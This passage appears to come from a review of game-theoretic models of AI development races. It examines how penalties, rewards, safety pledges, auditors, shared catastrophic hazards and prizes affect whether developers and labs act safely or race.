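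Even here, it is misleading to call the lost earnings lost innovation. Total sales are 4 per round whether developers work quickly or slowly, and finishing earlier is worth almost nothing in a distant race. Two unsafe developers gain only the money they save by skipping precautions. In the example, if both are unsafe, customers refuse to buy anything in a quarter of the rounds, so average total sales fall from 4 to 3 per round. The developers still make more profit because together they save 2 per round on precautions.

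That saving is large because the example makes precautions very expensive. A safe developer with a safe rival takes in 2 per round and spends 1 on safety. At this level of detection, if precautions cost a quarter of revenue or less, two safe developers would earn at least as much as two unsafe ones, even with no risk of a setback. The reversal would then disappear. Without detection, using the payoff table as Han and colleagues printed it, lowering the cost of precautions to a tenth of revenue would narrow the reversed zone from 0.25–0.50 to 0.05–0.10.

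Adding competitors makes the assumption more extreme. Han and colleagues report that the distant dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. In their example, five developers share an income of 6 per round and each pay 1 for precautions, so safety takes five sixths of revenue. Without detection, their formulas give a collective threshold of 0.83 and a selection threshold of 0.17 for Conditionally Safe. If retaliation carries its own risk, the selection threshold also rises to 0.83.

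Cimpeanu and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that regulators need to encourage risk-taking. They kept only the strategies Always Safe and Always Unsafe, and placed developers on networks where each races only against its neighbours. The results hardly changed on a regular grid. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many rivals and most have few, developers in long races took more risks when this benefited the group, so they needed little encouragement. They also did so in some cases where it did not benefit the group. The effect nearly vanished when the team divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, so it depends on well-connected developers earning more in total because they compete in more races.

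In the same simulations, safe behaviour spread very easily through long races. In a population of a thousand, making the single best-connected developer permanently safe was enough in most runs to make everyone safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues consider this a danger to innovation where the risk is low. If unsafe work also harms people outside the race, making one developer safe would be a simple way to prevent that harm.

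### When a setback hits both developers

An unsafe developer's setback may also destroy a fraction γ of its safe rival's earnings. This made no difference to the thresholds in a near race, but Han and colleagues show in an appendix that it raises the selection thresholds in a distant one. Without detection, and with the payoffs as printed, the thresholds are:

| Share of the rival's earnings lost (γ) | Collective | Selection, Conditionally Safe | Selection, Always Safe |
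|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Sharing the damage makes safe strategies less attractive, because precautions no longer protect a developer from its rival's accidents. The reversed dilemma zone shrinks and eventually disappears. Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves social welfare in distant races because developers then take more beneficial risks.

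At γ = 1, the Conditionally Safe developer keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p_r, almost exactly as it would if it bore the risk of its own unsafe work. The appendix's calculation therefore also gives the corrected threshold of 0.50.

The conclusion about welfare also depends on how accidents combine. The appendix leaves the earnings of two unsafe developers unchanged, which is right if a single disaster strikes both. If each could have its own accident, and either accident wiped out both developers' earnings, they would keep those earnings only with probability (1 − p_r)². The collective threshold would then fall from 0.50 to 0.29, so shared risk would be a reason for more caution.

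### Other limits of the model

The model gives an unsafe developer the same total risk of a setback however long the race lasts. If that risk is 0.4, it works out at about 0.8 per cent per round over the 67 rounds of a near race. Over the 667,000 rounds that an unsafe developer needs in a distant race, the risk per round is 10,000 times smaller. If it stayed at 0.8 per cent, a setback would be practically certain within the first thousand rounds. The total risk in long races would then nearly always be above every threshold, and the low-risk cases in which Han and colleagues want to encourage risk-taking would be rare. A developer would lose less if it could recover from a setback and carry on, but the model doesn't include recovery.

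Han and colleagues say that AI should benefit both developers and interested users, but their measure of welfare counts only developers. It leaves out harm to outsiders, and also what users gain from getting benefits sooner, such as the better cancer diagnosis that the team's public article mentions. In the simulated distant race, developers gain only 0.19 each per round if all are unsafe rather than safe. If each unsafe developer caused more than that in net harm to outsiders, safety would be better for society. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises race models in general for neglecting the social context of AI development, including users' behaviour, and for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests.

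In the model, developers gain speed only by cutting corners, not from better researchers or more computing power. This assumption matters in a near race because a skilled developer might otherwise win without taking risks. In a distant race, it mainly puts Always Safe at a disadvantage. The network study varies how many rivals each developer has but keeps the same assumption about speed.

In the model, safe work never leads to a total loss. If it did so 10 per cent of the time, the collective threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.40 in near races and from 0.50 to 0.55 in distant ones. Unsafe work would then have to be more dangerous before safety became the better collective choice. Han and colleagues present the model as a baseline for others to extend and do not discuss this assumption.

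They acknowledge that unsafe behaviour might delay supremacy once people discover it, and that public trust in AI could also change the timing, but their model includes neither effect. Han's 2023 summary stresses that the model makes no assumption about the date, because W is only the average number of rounds. But the chance of another round never changes, so in a race that averages 100 rounds, developers can expect about 100 more whether it has just begun or has already lasted 500. A distant race therefore never becomes a near one in this model, and developers never learn that they misjudged the distance.

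With Han and colleagues' payoffs as printed, when the probability of a setback is 0.4, a regulator should promote safety in a race of 100 rounds but risk-taking in a race of a million. A regulator that mistakes a near race for a distant one could therefore do serious harm. If retaliation carries its own risk and detection is weak, the regulator never has reason to promote risk-taking. A longer race then only narrows the range of risks at which it needs to promote safety.

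## Penalties, rewards and pledges in short and long races

An unsafe developer in a near race can lose a round of sales and still finish first and take the prize. In their paper on negative and positive incentives, Han and colleagues therefore studied penalties that slow unsafe developers down and rewards that speed safe ones up. They tested both only in races of 100 rounds. Most later additions to the model also cover only near races, so much less is known about how these policies would affect distant ones.

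### Slowing an unsafe rival

In this version of the model, developers punish each other. A punisher always works safely. When its rival makes an unsafe move, the punisher slows the rival by s_β steps per round and itself by s_α, starting in the next round. The punisher then advances 1 − s_α steps per round and the unsafe developer s − s_β. Further unsafe moves do not add to the penalty. Han and colleagues have in mind actions such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate with the offender.

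If the penalty slows each developer by one full step per round, with the other values as in the near race, the punisher stops advancing. The unsafe developer slows from 1.5 steps per round to half a step and wins after 198 rounds instead of 67. With a setback probability of 0.6, its expected payoff falls from 61 to 22 per round, because it waits three times as long for the same prize.

If both developers lose the same amount of speed and the prize is large, imitation favours punishers over Always Unsafe when the setback probability exceeds about

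1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, this threshold is 0.78 without a penalty, 0.71 if each developer loses half a step and 0.60 if each loses a full step. If each loses 1.5 steps, both stop, nobody wins the prize, and the threshold drops to 0.33. That equals the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment helps only if the punisher loses much less than the offender. Han and colleagues found that a strong penalty in an AI race can help even when both lose the same amount.

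That finding depends on measuring earnings per round. The unsafe developer still collects the whole prize, and punishment only delays it. Delay hurts a developer that could otherwise start another race, but not one racing for a prize it can win only once. In that case, a penalty that sets both developers back equally has almost no effect until it is strong enough to stop the race. A real company would then have to halt its own work to halt its rival's, and the rival might doubt that it would do so.

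### Over-regulation

A penalty is much more effective when it slows the punisher only a little. Suppose it slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the offender by a full step. The punisher then moves at 0.7 steps per round against its rival's 0.5 and wins the prize. It earns about 72 per round, and the unsafe developer earns about 2.

With those payoffs, imitation favours punishers over Always Unsafe at every setback probability, even those so low that developers earn more if they are all unsafe. At a setback probability of 0.1, a penalty that makes everyone safe lowers each developer's payoff by 18 per round. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

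Some unsafe work persists even when punishers lose little by imposing the penalty. Always Safe developers earn as much as punishers while nobody is unsafe, so they can displace the punishers by chance, and unsafe developers can then return. Han, Santos and colleagues argue in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that incentives are harder to set correctly in an AI race than in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is always the behaviour to encourage. In an AI race, the right behaviour to encourage depends on the risk, the speed advantage and the time-scale.

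Over-regulation in this sense is a loss only to developers. It is rare when they can win the prize only once, because they then earn more if they all act safely, except at the lowest risks.

### Helping a safe rival

A rewarder always works safely and speeds up any rival that does the same, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. The rival gains s_β steps per round and the rewarder gives up s_α, so two rewarders each advance 1 + s_β − s_α steps per round. Imitation favours rewarders over Always Unsafe when

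p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

Rewards therefore improve on plain safe work only if the rival gains more speed than the rewarder gives up. If the rewarder loses 1.5 steps and its rival gains 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

Rewarders rarely last, because an Always Safe developer accepts their help, gives none and wins the race. But rewarders can displace unsafe developers before Always Safe developers displace them, so rewards can make safe work more common even though few developers offer them. In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found that punishment reduces unsafe work at least as much as rewards do, unless giving help slows the rewarder a lot and speeds up the recipient by much more. In the innovation zone, rewards leave unsafe developers in the majority, which the team counts as an advantage. They recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly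 high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

The case for rewards in the innovation zone is weakened by their failure to bring about safe work with mutual help, which would be best for everyone if help were as efficient as in the example. Two rewarders would then finish in 40 rounds and earn 126 each per round, compared with 69 each for two unsafe developers at a setback probability of 0.1.

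Han and colleagues did not test penalties or rewards in a distant race. If the race lasts a million rounds, their formulas give very different results for the cheap penalty depending on whether a losing developer can still suffer a setback. As printed, the formulas apply the setback only to an unsafe developer that wins or ties. A punished developer loses the race and so escapes the risk. This puts the selection threshold for punishers at 0.67, slightly above the 0.64 for Always Safe developers without any penalty. If the setback can hit any unsafe developer, the threshold is 0.36. That is below the collective threshold of 0.50, so the penalty would cause over-regulation at setback probabilities between 0.36 and 0.50. How well Conditionally Safe does in a long race depends on the same assumption.

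### Punishing only those who break a pledge

A regulator that cannot tell the zones apart will sometimes punish unsafe work that it should have left alone. To avoid this, Han and colleagues propose punishing only developers that break a promise. Before the race, each of two developers can pledge to work safely in every round, and the agreement holds only if both pledge. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without penalty. If both pledge and one then works unsafely, the other can give up some of its own speed to slow it down, or an outside institution can slow it down instead.

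The model allows for sincere pledgers, cheats that pledge and then work unsafely, and developers that refuse. Some sincere pledgers punish cheats and others leave that to their peers. If a rival refuses to pledge, sincere pledgers work unsafely as well, from the first round. With the values of the near race and a negligible cost of pledging, each developer earns:

| Setback probability | Two sincere pledgers | A sincere pledger and an unsafe refuser | Two unsafe refusers |
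|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 31 | 31 |

A refuser earns the same whether it meets a pledger or another refuser, because both work unsafely against it. Pledgers earn more than refusers only when they meet other pledgers, and only if two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. The threshold at which selection favors pledgers over refusers is therefore the same as the collective threshold. Pledgers spread at a setback probability of 0.6, while refusers spread at 0.1 without being punished.

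The Conditionally Safe strategy fails in a short race because a developer using it learns one round too late that its rival is unsafe. If the rival refuses to pledge, a developer that has pledged learns this before the race begins, so it can keep pace and share the prize.

Punishment is still necessary to deter cheats. At a setback probability of 0.6, an unpunished cheat earns 61 against a sincere pledger, compared with 51 if it kept its word. The less burdensome penalty described above reduces the cheat's payoff to about 2. If punishing takes a full step from both developers, the cheat earns 22, but the punisher stops and its payoff is negative, so punishers have trouble spreading among cheats. The team's simulations also show some cheats surviving when punishing slows the punisher this much.

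Overall, Han and colleagues found that developers that refuse to pledge and work unsafely prevail at low risk, pledgers that punish cheats at intermediate risk, and developers that work safely without pledging at high risk. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the two policies across a range of risks and speed advantages. Penalties for all unsafe work make it rarer in both the dilemma zone and the innovation zone, whereas penalties for broken pledges greatly reduce it in the dilemma zone and avoid over-regulation.

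The result requires pledgers to abandon safety when a rival refuses to join them. If they stayed safe, they would be Always Safe developers, the refuser would win the prize, and the dilemma would return. Pledges also leave outsiders unprotected when both developers prefer to take risks, because the developers can decline to pledge. Han and colleagues modelled only pledges between two developers and left larger groups to future work.

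With pledges, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, but someone still has to monitor the developers. In the model, punishers see every unsafe move and respond in the next round, however long the race has lasted. In practice, monitors may have to detect and respond to violations faster as time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, one of which is ahead in AI. If the follower secretly breaks the pause at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it needs 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, because computing power keeps growing during the pause.

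The promises in the model are also binding, unlike most that AI companies have made so far. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and competition gradually weakens them.

Nobody has tested pledges in a distant race. Pledgers and refusers still earn the same when they meet, so the selection threshold for pledgers over refusers would match the collective threshold, which is 0.50 without detection. This would remove the reversed dilemma that Conditionally Safe creates in the original payoff table. It might not remove the reversal that occurs when customers detect a moderate share of unsafe work, because developers that are safe without pledging could still spread where unsafe work earns more.

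### Whom to target in an uneven network

The policies above treat all developers alike. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead asked which developers on their scale-free networks are worth targeting, in both near and distant races. Developers on these networks have four rivals on average, but a few, called hubs, have far more.

In near races, these networks make safe work more common than when everyone competes with everyone else. The dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear. The effect is stronger on networks where a developer's rivals also tend to compete with each other.

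The near race's payoffs may explain why hubs promote safety. Suppose a hub has 50 rivals and the setback probability is 0.6. If the hub and all its rivals are safe, it earns 51 from each race, or 2,550 in total. A small developer with three rivals can earn at most 183, so small developers tend to copy the hub whether or not it is safe. An unsafe hub therefore soon faces unsafe rivals and earns 31 from each race, or 1,550 in total. Because safe hubs eventually earn more than unsafe ones, other hubs copy them.

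Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best-connected developers, or hubs. In a near race with a setback probability of 0.5, safe work increased sharply as they converted the hubs and somewhat more as they converted developers with a medium number of rivals, then levelled off. At a probability of 0.1, where developers would earn more by being unsafe, unsafe work declined more gradually. Converting too few developers had little effect, even when the team gave them extra funding or speed. In a distant race, converting a single hub was usually enough.

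The team concludes that a regulator unsure of the risk and the race length should start with a small number of very well-connected developers. The payoffs partly support this. Being safe raises each developer's earnings by about a third in their near race with a setback probability of 0.5, but lowers them by about 13 per cent in their distant race with a setback probability of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.6.

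Targeting hubs works only if hubs exist and developers copy whoever earns most in total. A few companies competing for general supremacy would probably all be rivals of one another, so none would have the influence that a hub has in these simulations. The advice better suits an industry with many separate markets, where one large supplier may compete with hundreds of specialised firms.

### Auditors and regulators with their own incentives

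Penalties and pledges depend on somebody detecting unsafe work, and detection costs money. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private auditors to the race model. It fixes the prize at 100 per round, so its results apply only to near races.

An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies in the main example, or save the money and catch none. Investing lowers its payoff by 1 per company. Companies see whether their auditor has invested before they decide how to behave. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one.

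Bova and colleagues warn against paying auditors only for the offenders they catch. Companies with a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to unsafe work. In the simulations, these bounties left behaviour almost unchanged. The example's bounty of 1.2 is also too small, because an auditor with a 60 per cent detection rate would collect only 0.72 on average even if every company were unsafe. A larger bounty would attract good auditors for a while, but they would lose that income once the companies behaved safely.

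The alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 per company and take the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe one. A good auditor whose companies behave safely then makes 0.2. A poor auditor loses the payment when its companies turn unsafe, so it makes nothing. Many auditors in the simulations invested under this scheme, and unsafe work became less common in the dilemma zone.

Better detection isn't always an improvement by the team's measure, because above a detection rate of about 0.6, auditors begin to deter unsafe work that would have raised developers' earnings. A government that did all the auditing with the same detection rate would eliminate unsafe work throughout the dilemma zone but would also punish it in the innovation zone. Private auditors stop investing where they cannot deter companies, which Bova and colleagues consider a useful safeguard against over-regulation.

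The value of that safeguard depends on how often low-risk races occur. When the team calculates expected welfare, it gives equal weight to every setback probability from 0 to 1 and every speed advantage from 1 to 5. About 60 per cent of those combinations lie in the innovation zone and only 27 per cent in the dilemma zone, so over-regulation has a large effect on the result. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, for example a fifth of the benefit of having AI sooner.

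In the journal version, Bova et al. (2024) add that the payments work less well with about ten AI companies than with 50. This matters for the most advanced AI, which few companies can afford to develop. The scheme also needs a government that can itself identify unsafe companies the auditors missed. Some American states are considering a different arrangement, in which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives certifiers a financial reason to go easy on their clients.

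Regulators may also lack a reason to do their job well. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators together. Safe development spreads if governments reward effective regulators and the AI is not too risky for users. It also spreads if regulation is not too expensive and users trust AI only when the regulator is effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators, because users need a source of information about them.

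These models are closer to a distant race, in which developers earn their income from customers, because neither has a prize or a finishing line. However, they cover only single encounters. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses repeated encounters and defines trust as checking a developer less often. If customers check less often as a race goes on, detection will become less likely, whereas the race model keeps the detection probability constant for a million rounds.

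Among the recent models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does vary the length of the race, from 9 to 36 months. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. All of these lengths count as near races because the companies' payoffs don't include income from customers. In an illustrative 18-month scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers it to 54 per cent, while a common limit on the share used to make AI more capable lowers it to 4 per cent. Safety requirements without a speed limit do little to slow the race because each company still gains as much from being faster. If the race is shorter than about 13 months, companies race even harder than in the main scenario.

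Among the policies that researchers have added to Han's race model, only detection and permanently safe hubs have results for both race lengths:

| Instrument | Near race | Distant race | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection that costs a round's income | Almost no effect | Strong effect | Unsafe developers keep their place in the race |
| Penalties that slow unsafe developers | Less unsafe work; over-regulation at low risk if punishing is cheap | Untested | Punishers see unsafe moves and can slow a rival |
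| Rewards that speed up safe developers | Less unsafe work if help adds more speed than it costs; no over-regulation | Untested | Help can create extra speed |
| Penalties for broken pledges | Less unsafe work in the dilemma zone; no over-regulation | Untested | Pledgers work unsafely if a rival refuses to pledge |
| Making hubs permanently safe | Much more safe work after converting several hubs | One hub is usually enough, even where unsafe work would pay more | Developers copy whoever earns most in total |
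| Bounties for auditors that catch offenders | Almost no effect | Untested | Companies know how good their auditor is |
| Payments that auditors lose if they miss an offender | Less unsafe work; some over-regulation | Untested | The government can discover what auditors missed |

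## When rivals can hold to a slower pace

In the basic version of Han's race model, a setback ruins only the developer that took the risk. Several newer models assume instead that one firm's disaster ruins every firm. Each firm then has a selfish reason to want the whole industry to slow down, though not necessarily to slow down first. Researchers use these models to study whether self-interest alone can sustain pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability work so that safety work can keep up.

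### A safety threshold instead of a finishing line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of what it has developed so far, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot influence.

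There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters happen, called the hazard, stays above zero for as long as the frontier is above the threshold, even if both firms pause. Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but a constant hazard is enough to show how the model works.

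Until a disaster, each firm earns a profit of

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises the profits of both. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

In this model, the firms' choices depend on how far frontier capability is ahead of what safety work can handle. No firm wins a final prize, so an earlier arrival date for supremacy would affect those choices only if it meant that this gap was wider.

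### When pacing pays

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3, with time measured in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20 per cent a year. If both keep to the speed of the safety threshold, profits grow at 10 per cent a year and there is no danger. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by keeping to the slower speed once the hazard from racing exceeds 0.1 a year, or just under a 10 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

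The table gives the value of each course to a firm as a multiple of its current annual profit. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard).

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

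If the hazard is below 0.1, the firms cannot keep pacing permanently. Whatever its rival does, either firm can race and get at least the value of a joint race, which is more than it would get from pacing.

Between 0.1 and 0.25, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both prefer pacing, and a firm will pace if it expects its rival to race only if provoked. But if the rival races whatever happens, the firm will race too, because slowing down would mean giving up growth and soon losing control of the frontier.

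When the hazard is above 0.25, a firm that is ahead will slow down even if its rival never does. The leader gives up 25 percentage points of its own growth by holding the frontier at the threshold for a while, but it avoids the larger hazard. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer in its interest.

In general, the two cutoffs for a constant hazard are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Expectations matter in the region between them, which has width (1 − g)β and so exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other's profits. If β were 0, a firm would want to pace exactly when pacing would benefit both firms.

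Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the frontier is already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety work catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 0.2 prefer such a pause to endless racing only if it would last less than about 1.6 years. At a hazard of 0.3, the limit is 2.3 years. If the pause would take longer, they keep racing, even though racing forever makes a disaster certain. This limit is the closest thing in the model to a deadline, because self-interest can bring the firms back to a safe pace only while safety work is not too far behind.

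Faster safety work makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. The cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25 when g is 0.5. They fall to 0.04 and 0.1 when g is 0.8, and rise to 0.15 and 0.375 when g is 0.25. A short timeline would therefore make pacing harder if it left less time for safety work per unit of new capability.

The firms consider only their own profits, so what is best for them may not be safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development above the threshold than by pacing. In the example, this can happen when the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.2. If the firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, they would find it easier to keep to the safe pace.

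### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see the other's capability. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until the firm deploys it, the model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and poses no danger.

A firm that breaks the pace can now race for the whole lag before its rival reacts. Both firms then race at the same speed, so the first keeps its lead until a disaster strikes. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5.0, while secretly racing is worth 4.6 if the lag is one year and 5.6 if it is three years. The firms keep to the slower pace only if the lag is shorter than about 1.8 years, or 4.6 years if the hazard is 0.2.

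Once the hazard reaches 0.25, firms can sustain pacing no matter how long a rival takes to notice cheating. Even a firm that was never caught would gain only 25 percentage points of growth while taking on a hazard at least as large. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium outcome, however great the hazard, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot hold the frontier back on its own.

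Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow internal development. They probably understate the case for doing so because they assume that internal models are harmless. In a May 2026 report that they cite, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), which appeared two months before *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studies firms that can only race or stop for good. In its model, danger comes from developing the technology and ends when both firms stop, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of capability. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, there is a point after which a firm that stops can rely on its rival to stop too, and no equilibrium takes the frontier past that point.

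Rivalry can still lead firms to accept a much higher hazard before they stop. In one example, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 if capability had no effect on their shares, but they may continue until it reaches 0.8 if shares depend moderately on capability.

If a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, and the threshold is an average delay of 15 units. With that delay, the rival would notice before disaster only about once in 16 attempts. Racing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance that the rival will follow is enough reason to stop.

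A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent. From 9 to 17 per cent, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 per cent, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the hazard is high. At a hazard of 0.6, endless racing is ruled out only if each firm puts the chance above 38 per cent.

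Better monitoring has mixed effects when trust is low. If the average delay falls from 2 units to 1.25, the 17 per cent needed to rule out endless racing falls to 13 per cent, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow sooner. But the 9 per cent needed for both to stop at once rises to 11 per cent. When news arrives quickly, a firm loses little by racing until it knows its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops.

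### Three labs competing for a prize

Rivals find it harder to hold to a slower pace when there is a prize for arriving early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* combines such a prize with a disaster that ruins everyone. Three labs cross a "takeoff period", the stretch from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science. They cross it in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule. The rule sets the share of computing power that every lab spends on making AI more capable, and this share is chosen to be best for the three labs together.

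Racing labs go faster for two reasons. The first is that arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance, compared with 33 per cent if all three arrive together. That gain comes entirely from its rivals' chances, so the labs as a group gain nothing when they all hurry. The second reason is that a disaster destroys the business of all three labs, but each lab considers only the damage to its own when deciding how fast to go.

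The table shows what the labs do if either reason disappears. The 37 months follow from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

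The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. Ending the contest alone lowers it to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of that reduction. But if the labs already count the whole hazard, ending the contest lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 per cent, or 39 per cent of the reduction. The effects of the contest and of the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share, and the split depends on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction.

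The contest explains a large share of the gap partly because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the contest's strength to produce that figure. The paper therefore attributes to the contest whatever impatience and uncounted hazard cannot explain. The share is also smaller if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest explains an average of 44 per cent of the gap.

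If one lab alone cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe in this model falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring. Most of this fall comes from removing the lab's own third of the hazard, which alone would lower the chance to about 61 per cent. The other two labs cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. Each is now more likely to win the prize anyway, so it has slightly less to gain from speed, but it still has a rival to beat.

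Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both forces. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all three closer to danger, so the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Openness could make a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but there teams learn only how capable their rivals are, whereas these labs share the capability itself. Real publication would work less well because it comes with delays, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals.

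The appendix varies how long the takeoff period lasts when labs spend half their computing power on capability. If the strength of the contest stays the same, the results are:

| Takeoff period at that spending | Share that racing labs choose | Their actual takeoff period | Catastrophe, racing | Catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 8% |
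| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 5% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 4% |

Labs race harder when the period is short. Each version starts from the same 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at half the computing power, so a shorter period is more dangerous per month, and each month cut from it avoids more risk. Even so, lengthening the period from 9 to 36 months lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe by only 11 percentage points, while the common rule lowers it by more than 60 points at every length.

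All these figures depend on a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other inputs, such as the size of the prize, are assumptions, so the direction of the results is more informative than the numbers.

### When a larger disaster does not deter

Among Fudenberg and Koh's firms, a greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and gains a system worth V if it turns out to be safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

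leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

Suppose V is 60, I is 10, π is one half and D is 100. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each player would rather deploy first, even though the expected payoff from doing so is negative. If D is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 480 and the follower 500. The difference is still 20 because both players suffer the disaster equally, whatever its size.

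In this example, leading is better than following once V exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V exceeds 120, or 1,020 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 20 and the higher threshold the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the disaster.

Tan infers that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable accident, would not stop the race. The players would expect a larger D, but that would not change how leading compares with following. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. A player that gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 per cent will deploy once V exceeds 10 instead of 20, and a larger D makes it more eager to deploy.

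An accident might also convince the players that their systems are less likely to be safe, an effect this argument doesn't cover. If π falls from one half to one quarter, the value at which they start deploying doubles from 20 to 40.

The argument also leaves out the case where neither player deploys. Both then get 0, which is better than the leader's expected loss of 30. A player therefore does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to deploy only if it thinks the rival is about to. Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem of expectations at intermediate hazards. Tan justifies ignoring it by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating by default. Warning shots fail in Tan's argument more because of that assumption about the rival than because the rivals share the damage.

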